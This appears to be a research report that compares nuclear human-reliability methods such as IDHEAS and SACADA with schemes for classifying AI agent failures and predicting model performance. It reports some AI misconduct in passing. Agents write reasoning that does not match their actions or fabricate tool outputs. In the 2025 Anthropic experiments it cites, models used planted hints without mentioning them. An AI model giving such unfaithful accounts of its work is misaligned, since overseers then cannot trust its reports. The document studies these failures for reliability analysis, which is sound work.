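People in two domains can make errors equally often but have different recorded error rates if the databases count errors differently. Suppose workers make 10 slips in 1,000 operations, correct six of them, and cause a reportable event with one of the other four. The recorded rate is 1 percent if the database counts every slip, 0.4 percent if it leaves out corrected slips, and 0.1 percent if it uses event reports.

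This problem arises even within nuclear data, as the NRC's own simulator database, SACADA, shows. Chang, Franklin and Criscione (2016) explain in *Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* that instructors rate performance against training requirements, which are stricter than the definition of failure in a risk assessment. In one case, a crew was slow to switch to the procedure for inadequate core cooling. The supervisor noticed and the delay did not affect control of the plant, but the instructors still rated the response unsatisfactory. Instructors rated 89 of 7,042 responses unsatisfactory, or 1.3 percent. The human error probability would be lower, but how much lower can't be determined from the ratings.

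Checking by colleagues is harder to adjust for than a definition. SHEEP participants worked alone, while full-scope crews could correct one another. RIL 2024-05 compares how many errors licensed operators corrected in each setting:

| Kind of task | Crew, digital control room | Crew, analog control room | Alone, CNS | Alone, Rancor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 15 of 27 | 6 of 17 | 1 of 12 | No errors |
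| Planning the response | 40 of 146 | 23 of 83 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 18 |
| Execution | 10 of 77 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 9 | 7 of 34 |

Working in a crew seems to help most with correcting errors in gathering information. Crews in digital control rooms corrected more than half of these errors, while operators working alone on CNS corrected one in 12. The same crews were no better than the lone operators at correcting execution errors. Crews in analog rooms corrected a larger share of execution errors, and Park and colleagues suspect that the extra work of navigating screens makes errors harder to correct in digital rooms.

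When the NRC staff estimated the lowest human error probabilities (HEPs), they divided an error rate by 5 if one kind of check was missing. Correcting 15 of 27 errors lowers the rate by a factor of 2.3, and correcting 10 of 77 lowers it by a factor of 1.15. Colleagues may also prevent some errors before they happen, and those would not be included in these counts. Even so, using a single adjustment for missing checks looks unsafe when the benefit of checks varies this much with the task and the control room.

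### Variation within a category

Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021), in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability*, point out that even carefully coded tasks with the same codes differ between scenarios, plants and crews. Pooling them gives a good estimate of the average but makes the estimate for any one case seem more certain than it is.

A test on artificial data compared a pooled estimate of error probability with a model that allowed for variation. The true error probabilities had a median of 5 percent and mostly lay between 2.5 and 10 percent. After 1,000 observations, the pooled estimate had a 90 percent range of 4.6 to 7.1 percent, which was much too narrow. The model that allowed for variation gave a range of 1.1 to 14 percent, which was too wide but included the true range.

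The difference matters when an analyst has a little local evidence. Suppose two of ten crews at a particular plant fail. The mean human error probability would rise only from 5.5 to about 6 percent if the starting estimate came from 200 pooled observations, but from 5.2 to 9.3 percent under the model that allows for variation. An analyst who borrows a rate from another domain has even more reason to update it with local evidence.

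### Predicting a domain from the others

None of these comparisons tests the transfer assumption across the domains that IDHEAS-DATA combines. A decisive test would predict the error rates of one domain from all the others:

1. Remove every row from one domain, such as aviation, and estimate the base HEPs and weights from the rest.
2. Have coders assign failure modes and attributes to the aviation studies without seeing their error rates.
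3. Predict each rate, with a range, and compare it with the observed one.
4. Repeat the process for each domain, with nuclear plants as the most important case.

The coders must not see the results because the coding rules require judgment, such as whether to classify a faulty readback as a failure of detection or of understanding. To show that the attributes add something, the predictions should also be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as the average rate for the failure mode regardless of attributes. Scoring base rates and weights separately would show whether only the weights transfer.

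An error rate borrowed from another domain can be useful even if it is inexact. If nine in ten held-out rates fell within a factor of five of their predictions, an analyst could borrow a rate and give it an uncertainty range of a factor of five in either direction. Radziszewski and Sakurahara's Bayesian approach would suit this test if a term for differences between domains were added.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether error rates transfer between domains. The NRC's 2025 verification of IDHEAS-DATA does not show that they do, because the rates could fail to transfer even if every entry matched its source.

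The SHEEP averages allow a very small test of transfer. If inexperience multiplied error rates by the same factor on both simulators, the operators' error rate on CNS would be the students' rate there (1.68%) multiplied by the ratio of the operators' rate to the students' rate on Rancor (0.59/0.95), or about 1.0%. The observed rate was 0.51%. The pooled counts also give a prediction about twice the observed rate. This twofold error is modest compared with the tenfold differences between analysts, but the test only covers transfer from one nuclear simulator to another and averages over all tasks.

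*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory has proposed a way to infer full-scope error rates from such differences. The paper reports no test of this method against full-scope data that the laboratory had set aside. The study itself also relies on a form of transfer. It uses students' errors on CNS to estimate how much one failure raises the chance of the next, because professional operators made too few errors there to analyze.

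Data may be the main obstacle to a strict test, because matching attributes closely enough to isolate the effect of the domain can leave almost no errors to compare. Chang and colleagues started with 1,990 decisions in SACADA and kept only those with the same procedures, familiarity, workload and other conditions. None of the remaining 201 decisions was unsatisfactory, which is compatible with any error rate up to about 1 percent. When they changed one condition, selecting decisions in which crews relied on knowledge instead of a procedure, one of 115 was unsatisfactory.

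The NRC gives priority to nuclear data where available, which reduces its dependence on transfer. It has far less nuclear data for work outside the control room, such as connecting portable pumps after a flood. For that work, analysts have to rely more on rates from other fields, and they have few nuclear results to check them against.

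## Classifying AI failures from records of what the system did

Nuclear analysts have a single structure for comparing a pilot's errors with a reactor operator's, while researchers who study AI failures have many structures, most of them published since 2025. These researchers mainly study agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task in steps, such as running a search, reading the results and editing a file. A trace is the record of those steps, often with the text the model wrote before each action. Most traces come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored outcomes. The score shows only how many tasks an agent failed, so people read the traces and label what went wrong.

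### The main labelling schemes

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents, each built on a large language model (LLM), share a task. The study involved six expert annotators and covered seven systems and more than 200 tasks. The resulting scheme, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result. The dataset has 1,642 traces.

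To measure agreement between labellers, Cemri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance)/(1 − p_chance)

If two people agree on 90 percent of traces and would agree on 50 percent by guessing, κ is 0.8. Human labellers reached a κ of 0.88 on 15 traces and 0.79 on systems not used to build the scheme. Between a model's labels and the human labels, κ was 0.77.

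*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the part of the agent that produced them: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. An agent that forgets which rooms it has visited has a memory error, and one that misjudges its own progress has a reflection error. Experts labelled 200 failed traces, half from simulated household chores and the rest from web shopping and general research questions. A later version of the work, *AgentDebug*, reports that its automatic method found the faulty step with accuracy 17 percent higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method.

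*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels every error in a trace, not only the one that made the run fail. Its 148 traces contain 1,987 spans (single logged operations, such as a call to a model or a tool), and 575 of the spans contain 841 errors between them. The error categories fall under reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42 percent of the errors.

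Reviewers of 63 traces changed the labels of about 5 percent of spans, from which Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, which is easier than producing the same ones independently. Only 29 percent of spans contained an error, and if all the changes were to those spans, the reviewers altered nearly one in five of them. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent at giving both the location and category of errors. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

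Of the 2026 successors, *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a scheme for any kind of agent. Annotators labelled 170 failed traces from 11 settings, including retail customer service and the diagnosis of faults in cloud computing. They first marked every failure in a trace, then chose the critical one, defined as the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover, and assigned it to one of nine categories. They built these categories on three settings and froze them before labelling 45 traces from other datasets, to test whether the list was complete enough for new material. Three annotators labelled 30 traces independently, and their agreement had a mean κ of 0.89. Labelling the full set took 62.5 hours of human work. The paper's automatic method improved the categorization of failures by 30 percent over its own baseline models, again in relative terms.

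A second successor, Who&When Pro, reverses the procedure. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers inserted a known error into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failed traces with known causes. The mix of errors reflects what the developers inserted, so it does not show how often agents make each kind unprompted.

### Comparison with the five IDHEAS functions

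The table sets categories from four schemes beside the IDHEAS functions, according to their definitions. Some could reasonably go in another row.

| IDHEAS function | MAST | Zhu and colleagues | TRAIL | Barke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No clear counterpart | Failure to retrieve from memory | Poor information retrieval | No clear counterpart |
| Understanding | Failure to ask for clarification | Misread outcome; misjudged progress | Misread tool output; misidentified problem | Misread tool output |
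| Decisionmaking | Drifting off the task; stopping too early | Inefficient plan; ignored constraint | Wrong tool; departure from the goal | Wrong plan after misreading the user's goal |
| Action execution | Repeated step; action that contradicts the reasoning | Wrong format or parameter | Formatting error | Invalid tool call; departure from a correct plan |
| Interteam coordination | Withheld information; ignored input from another agent | No counterpart | Poor division of a task among agents | No counterpart |
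| No single function | Missing or incorrect verification | Step limit; tool failure | Invented facts; service errors | Invented information; incomplete request; safety block; system failure |

The last row combines problems that IDHEAS would treat separately. A tool failure would count as broken equipment, not as a cognitive error. A run that hits its step limit resembles a crew that runs out of time, which IDHEAS puts in P_t. An incomplete request is a circumstance, which the NRC would code under the factor for information. In Barke and colleagues' customer-service traces, incomplete requests, requests for which no tool existed and system failures together account for 41 percent of the critical failures. An analyst using IDHEAS might exclude all of these from the cognitive count, or might decide that the agent should have asked for the missing details and code many of them as failures of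 understanding or decisionmaking.

Invented information is harder to classify. People sometimes report a reading they never took, but IDHEAS has no function for this, and an agent that fabricates a tool's output has not misperceived anything. MAST and Who&When Pro treat verification as a separate category, while IDHEAS divides it among its processors, so checking a reading belongs to detection and checking the effect of an action belongs to action execution. Apart from verification, the groups in Who&When Pro (perception, reasoning, planning, action and coordination) closely match the five IDHEAS functions.

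Of the IDHEAS functions, detection is the one the four schemes cover least. Two of them have no clear category for an agent that overlooks a line in a file, even if it reasons well from what it did read. None of the four has a category specifically for acting without authorization, which falls under decisionmaking in IDHEAS.

Classifying coordination failures requires deciding where one team ends, a question that troubled Stetkar in the NRC's drafts. The agents in MAST share a coordinating program and a workspace. If they count as one team, IDHEAS would assign their communication errors to the other four functions and leave the fifth empty. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that have different owners and keep their information private, so they fit the IDHEAS definition of separate teams much better. Some of its failure modes have no equivalent in MAST because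 they cannot arise without separate owners or private information. It omits three MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, because they require a shared process.

A hierarchy like the NRC's would also let analysts match the level of detail to the amount of data available. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types under 17 broader categories at two levels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broader categories but only 81 percent of the detailed types. It took 2,000 runs to find 99 percent of the detailed types.

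### How far labellers agree

The high κ values for MAST and AgentRx come from small samples, and results from later work are more mixed. *CUADebug* (2026) covers 204 failed attempts to operate a computer through its screen. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 traces of unsafe behavior. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the decisive error in long traces, some from the benchmark τ²-Bench and others with more code. *BenchTrace* (2026) compared two models as labellers on six kinds of task, such as text games and shopping.

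| Work | What the labellers judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *CUADebug* | Broad category; subtype | 94.6%; 85.8% |
| *Failure as a Process* | Several labels per trace | κ of 0.78 to 0.94 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Decisive step | κ of 0.91 on τ²-Bench, 0.67 on the other traces |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Category of error | "Fair" on both |
| *ATBench* | Source of risk; failure mode | 82–86%; 60–72% (match with final labels) |
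| *BenchTrace* | Failure mode (two models) | κ of 0.23 to 0.64 |

Some of these figures overstate how reliable the labels are. Of the code-heavy traces, *TRAJDEBUG* kept only the 86 on which at least two of the three annotators agreed about the step, and then measured agreement on those. In *Failure as a Process*, a model helped with the annotation, which may have led both annotators to the same answer.

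People seem to agree least when a label requires a judgment about thinking. The students in *ATBench* matched the final label for the source of a risk about 85 percent of the time, but the label for the failure mode only 67 percent of the time. The best model matched the failure mode label 16.5 percent of the time. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which analyzes 800 runs by research agents, found agreement easier when a failure left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the final report. It treats its findings on "cognitive depth" as less certain. IDHEAS classifies every failure by a cognitive function, so a version for AI would depend on labels that require judgments about thinking.

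### Whether the labelled step caused the failure

Two labellers can agree on the cause of a failure and both be wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took failed runs by a coding agent, restored the computer to its state after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. If the agent succeeds in 60 percent of restarts from just before a step and 10 percent from just after it, that step removed most of its chance of success.

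They measured 47 failed runs in this way, with an average of 331 restarts each. They also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each run, using instructions from the Traverse benchmark. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes this benchmark, for which people marked first mistakes in runs of 20 to 200 steps. The models gave 188 answers, of which 26 were "no mistake". The agent's chance of success had not fallen at 66 percent of the 162 steps they marked, and only seven answers named the step with the largest fall. Two of the models also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

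A human annotator did somewhat better, flagging only one of the ten successful runs. But Shen and colleagues tested ten steps that the annotator had marked, and at five of them the chance of success had not fallen either.

A labelled step can contain a real mistake even if the tests found no effect, so these results do not show that two-thirds of the labels pointed at harmless steps. The agent might usually repair the mistake, or the task might already be lost, as it was for 43 of the labels. The tests can also miss small effects. They used at least 16 restarts on each side of a labelled step, and with 16, they would miss a true fall in the success rate from 0.5 to 0.4 about a third of the time. The 47 runs came from only 21 tasks, because the method needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

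The labels did not, however, help in choosing where to restart the agent. Restarting at a model's label lowered the expected success rate by 0.03 to 0.08, while restarting at the point chosen from the measured chances raised it from 0.44 to 0.57. Agreement between models is also weak evidence. The two GPT-6 models marked the same step in 52 of 57 runs, probably because they are closely related, while the most similar pair of distinct models did so in only 21.

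### Written reasoning as evidence

Records of human error rarely contain the worker's thoughts, but records of AI failures can include text that the model wrote before it acted. A labeller could use this text to decide whether the model overlooked an error message or read it and drew the wrong conclusion, but only if the text reflects what produced the action.

An agent's stated reasoning sometimes doesn't match its actions. In one trace from Deshpande and colleagues, the agent wrote that it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task on the screen. MAST lists this mismatch as a failure mode, and it accounts for 13.2 percent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues report.

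Labellers can catch these cases because the words and the action conflict, but they cannot catch a false explanation that is plausible. In experiments published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints to the answers in test questions, and reasoning models that used a hint usually did not mention it in their written reasoning. An agent could likewise give a sensible reason for choosing a tool when something else in its instructions had determined the choice.

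The problem is worst for distinctions between cognitive functions. Another TRAIL agent meant to print the first 20 entries of a folder listing but printed its first 20 characters, then wrote that the listing did not seem to contain file paths. The annotators labeled the printout a formatting error and the remark a hallucination. In IDHEAS, the printout would be a failure of action execution, but the remark could be a failure of detection, a failure of understanding, or just a consequence of the first error. The main evidence for choosing among these is the agent's own account. A researcher could get around this with restarts like those of Shen and colleagues, by correcting the printout, letting the agent continue, and seeing whether the false belief disappears.

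### Shares and rates

Most schemes for classifying AI failures count errors but not attempts, as do the rankings of accident causes that the NRC uses. *UniACE* (2026), for example, labels only failed runs and reports how the labels divide among six categories. The 14 percentages in MAST add up to 100 because they are shares of the recorded failures rather than failure rates.

Data from Barke and colleagues show why calculating how often an error causes failure requires the total number of runs. Misread tool output caused 20.5 percent of the critical failures in customer service and 34.1 percent in Magentic-One, a system that browses the web and handles files. In customer service, 39 of 115 runs failed, eight of them because of misread output, so this error caused 7 percent of all runs to fail. The Magentic-One sample includes only failures and gives no total number of runs. If the system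 failed in 20 percent of its runs, the rate would also be 7 percent, but if it failed in 80 percent, the rate would be 27 percent.

An error's share of failures can also change when its frequency does not. Suppose the developers of the customer-service agent eliminated all 13 failures caused by incomplete requests. Misread tool output would then account for 8 of 26 failures instead of 8 of 39, a rise from 21 to 31 percent.

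To be comparable to a human error probability, an AI error rate has to be calculated per opportunity for the error rather than per run, because runs differ in how many opportunities they contain. If an agent has an independent 1 percent chance of misreading each tool output, it has about a 3 percent chance of misreading at least one in a run with three outputs and about a 26 percent chance in a run with 30. The denominator for misreadings would be the number of outputs the agent had to read.

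A few datasets partly address this by labelling successful runs as well. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 17.4 percent of the spans in failed runs and 6.3 percent of those in successful ones. Counts based on failed runs alone exclude the errors in successful runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labels individual steps in 1,000 runs, both successful and failed. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but relatively high accuracy per step, so error rates for steps and for whole runs can rank models differently.

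In TRAIL, errors occurred in 383 of 977 spans (39 percent) on general research questions and in 192 of 1,010 spans (19 percent) on software repairs. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the two kinds of work, because a different model did each and Deshpande and colleagues added restrictions to the software tasks to provoke errors. The denominators also cover all kinds of operations. Calculating how often an agent fails at understanding would require counting the spans in which it had something to understand, including those it got right.

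## Predicting AI performance from measured abilities

IDHEAS assumes that a few kinds of mental work underlie every job. If a few shared abilities likewise determined how AI systems perform, researchers could measure them on existing benchmarks and predict failures on new tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a method for this called annotated demand levels (ADeLe). They rate each test item for the abilities it demands, estimate each model's level of those abilities, and use the ratings to predict which items a model will get right.

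### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scoring guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and finding specific elements in a body of information, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in textbooks, tests or websites) and volume (the logarithm of the time a competent person would need). Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, which is 75 percent for a question with four choices.

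In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for social cognition and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Like a PIF attribute in IDHEAS, these ratings describe the task, not whoever performs it.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

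### From test results to an ability profile

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items on which no other demand is rated higher. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 percent of the natural science items correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower its average score to below 40 percent, because a benchmark score depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Its ability would stay the same, because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

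The method separates abilities only partly. An item rated 4 for both reasoning and knowledge counts toward both curves, so a gap in knowledge can lower the reasoning estimate. The fit also assumes zero success at level 20 and gives this invented point half the total weight. If a strong model still succeeds at level 5 more than half the time, the invented point largely determines where its curve crosses 50 percent. OpenAI's o1 already answered 84 percent of all items correctly, and today's models are far stronger, so measuring them would require harder items.

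### How well the ratings predict success

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, to predict from an item's 19 numbers whether the model would succeed on it. They compared this forest with one that used numerical representations of the item's words and with a small language model they trained on the item's text.

The researchers scored their predictions by AUROC, the probability that an item the model got right receives a higher predicted chance of a correct answer than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They first predicted results on new items from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks they had held out, and finally on whole held-out benchmarks. Holding out whole benchmarks resembles predicting one domain in IDHEAS-DATA from the others.

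Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested several simpler predictors in the supplement to their *Nature* paper. The table combines both sets of results, averaged across models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
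| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Representations of words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The 19 numbers had no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they held up better on new benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the overall difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, that rating alone achieved about four-fifths of the improvement over guessing that all 19 numbers achieved. Much of the predictive power therefore comes from general difficulty, and separate abilities add a moderate amount.

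When Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o to rate the items, the result for new benchmarks was almost the same (0.74), so the ratings do not merely reflect which items are hard for GPT-4o.

Models that reason at length before answering were harder to predict. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model. The leading models now reason this way, so the o1 result is more relevant. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.

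An AI equivalent of a human error probability would also need the right value, not just the right ranking. On new benchmarks, predicted and observed success rates differed by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained language model. An error of 3.7 points is tolerable if a model fails on a quarter of items, but it is too large to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent.

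### Combining several abilities

Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no trained predictor. For each demand, it converts the difference between the model's ability *a* and the item's demand *d* into a chance of success:

σ(a − d) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d))

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's chances of meeting the four demands are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their average is 0.67, although the second ability is far too low for the item. Multiplying the four chances, as IDHEAS does with the success probabilities of its functions, gives 0.07.

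On the real items, averaging had an AUROC of 0.741. A geometric mean, which ranks items in the same order as multiplying, had 0.738. A compromise between the two did best, at 0.757. These differences are too small to show whether a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, built a similar method with a different list of 18 abilities. They had two language models rate nearly 20,000 items for the abilities each one demanded. They dropped two abilities because the models' ratings hardly correlated: attention combined with inhibitory control, and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). They merged the remaining 16 into eight because items that demanded one ability usually demanded others too. A scheme modeled on IDHEAS could also have trouble rating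 attention, which detection in IDHEAS relies on heavily.

Prunty and colleagues then asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work and used the answers to score six AI systems for different activities. The scores can be used to compare systems, but they are not probabilities of success. An ability profile also leaves out what a system tends to do, such as ignoring a restriction it is able to follow. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to such propensities.

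For coding agents, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use one ability for the language model and one for its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

Here each θ is an ability and β is the task's difficulty, estimated from the task's description, code, tests and solution. This method predicted success on held-out tasks better than the agent's average success rate did. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.937 with one ability per agent and one difficulty per task. That figure measures how well the model fits results already observed, so it is not comparable with the accuracy of predictions for new benchmarks.

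### Two schemes from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it. Each component contributes up to 10 percent of an overall score.

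Equal weighting can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks on nine components and none on the tenth scores 90 percent, but the geometric mean of its ten marks is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore compares systems under several kinds of average, some of which penalize uneven marks more.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the score also leaves out autonomous agency and that the definition does not state whether performance in response to prompts is enough. An agent could have every component and still fail by acting on its own at the wrong moment.

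*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that also starts from human abilities. Endigest, a site that publishes AI-written summaries, lists ten: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. According to Endigest, evaluators would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of people, then locate each system within the range of human results. Many of the tests still had to be built, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to create them.

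DeepMind's list has closer counterparts to the IDHEAS functions, such as perception and attention, which correspond to detection. But comparing a system with people does not give its failure rate. A system that beats 90 percent of people on a memory test may still fail half the items if most people fail more. The ADeLe team criticizes both schemes for lacking scales that measure how demanding a task is, without which an evaluator cannot match a system's abilities to a new task (ADeLe Team, *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*).

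### One general factor

Another approach is to infer the abilities from the scores themselves. Researchers can use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

Early results differed on the number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and others found three in 2023: language modeling, comprehension and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in 2024.

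Most later work supports a dominant general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 percent of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also retained one factor for a set of economic benchmarks, because the second factor explained less variation than expected from random data. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70 percent of the variation, but two more factors exceeded the threshold for random data.

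*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives the highest share, 90 percent, but it covers only 19 models and five benchmarks. It used principal component analysis, which does not separate variation that benchmarks share from variation specific to each. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding benchmark and a test of advanced knowledge, although some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models.

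The ADeLe Team attributes such disagreements to the choice of models and benchmarks. If every model in a sample has an ability, or none does, that ability explains no differences between them, so factor analysis produces no factor for it. The method can therefore miss an ability that matters greatly for the next generation of models or a new kind of task.

If a single general factor underlay a scheme's five functions, five scores would rank models in much the same order as one score would, but the functions could still be distinct. Suppose three models fail at detection in 8, 4 and 1 percent of opportunities, and at decisionmaking in 16, 8 and 2 percent. The two rates are perfectly correlated. But a clearer file format might halve the first model's detection failures and leave its decisions unchanged, so a developer would still need to know which function had failed.

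A general factor is also likely to appear in results from existing benchmarks, because most tasks require an AI model to take in information, interpret it and produce an answer. A fairer test would use tasks that isolate each function as far as possible. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a suitable statistical model, the bifactor model, in which a score depends on one general factor and one factor specific to the benchmark. Researchers could replace the benchmark factors with one for each function and check whether the function factors improve predictions on held-out tasks.

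*AGC-Bench* (2026) offers limited evidence of an ability beyond reasoning. It found a creativity factor across 83 models that remained after it controlled for differences in reasoning. But it measured reasoning with only one kind of letter puzzle, so the remaining factor could still be largely general ability.

### Correlation across models and mechanisms within one

Abilities can rise together because developers improve everything at once. Newer cars tend to have both better brakes and better engines, although the two are separate systems. Language models have grown in both size and training data, and in the 2023 study the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. A general factor could therefore reflect differences in how much developers invested, even if comprehension and planning share no mechanism within a model.

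Researchers can also miss a mechanism that two abilities share. If all the models in a sample have it equally, their scores will not reveal the connection. To find it, researchers would have to intervene in a single model, for instance by disabling one component and testing whether both abilities decline.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

An analyst can't safely assume that a benchmark called "reasoning" measures understanding without rating its individual items. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their items demand. It gave each benchmark a percentage score, which matches the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number either claimed or measured. The highest score was 40 percent, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine of the 14 scored zero.

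A benchmark can fail this comparison in two ways. First, it may require abilities other than the one it is supposed to measure. A Chinese civil service examination presented as a test of logical reasoning also requires considerable knowledge and other abilities, so a wrong answer does not show which one was lacking. Second, its items may be too similar in difficulty to distinguish a moderate ability from a high one, as in some tests of reasoning about time.

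A benchmark that scores zero can still be useful, because the score depends partly on how the team translated each benchmark's claims into its own 18 scales, none of which is specifically for time. But the results are a good reason to code AI failures item by item, as the NRC staff coded tasks within a study, instead of relying on the benchmark's name.

### Whether human categories fit AI

Human abilities may also be the wrong categories for describing a language model. Zhou and colleagues consider "working memory" and "processing speed" uninformative for AI, although both are standard in human psychology. Prunty and colleagues point out that human tests assume an adult with ordinary basic skills, but a model may lack a basic skill and still excel at an advanced one. Published tests are also likely to be in a model's training data, so a model may score high on a test of social understanding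 because it has seen similar examples.

An AI model's error rate can depend as much on how common the answer is as on the mental work the task requires. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The decoding steps were the same, so a scheme that classified tasks only by those steps would have predicted the same error rate for both. GPT-4 is an old model, and the effect may be smaller in current ones.

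An IDHEAS-style scheme can still include such an effect as a circumstance that makes errors more likely. ADeLe's atypicality scale comes close to doing this. Leaving out atypicality, volume and unguessability lowered the AUROC on new benchmarks only from 0.75 to 0.73, but atypicality correlates with many of the other demands, so they may partly make up for its absence.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to code. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model can answer two very similar phrasings differently even though their demand ratings would usually be the same. They also say recent models are less sensitive. An evaluator could test several phrasings and report the average failure rate, but could not use the ratings to predict which phrasing would fail.

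Supporters of human categories can reply that the categories need only predict failures, not describe what happens inside a model. The ADeLe Team's results suggest that the choice of categories matters, although the team says the initial choice matters little as long as researchers test how well the categories predict. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels, had an AUROC of 0.58 on new benchmarks, and a scheme based on six common uses of language models had 0.56. Both did worse than the single difficulty rating.

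Nobody appears to have tested the five IDHEAS functions in this way. The results for these two schemes suggest that a function's name alone would predict little, and that an AI version of IDHEAS would also need graded attributes, such as how much information must be read.

Preventing failures also takes more than good prediction. Unguessability was one of the two most useful numbers for predicting whether a model would answer correctly, but adding multiple-choice options to a question would raise the model's score without improving any of its abilities.

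## Building an IDHEAS-style record of AI failures

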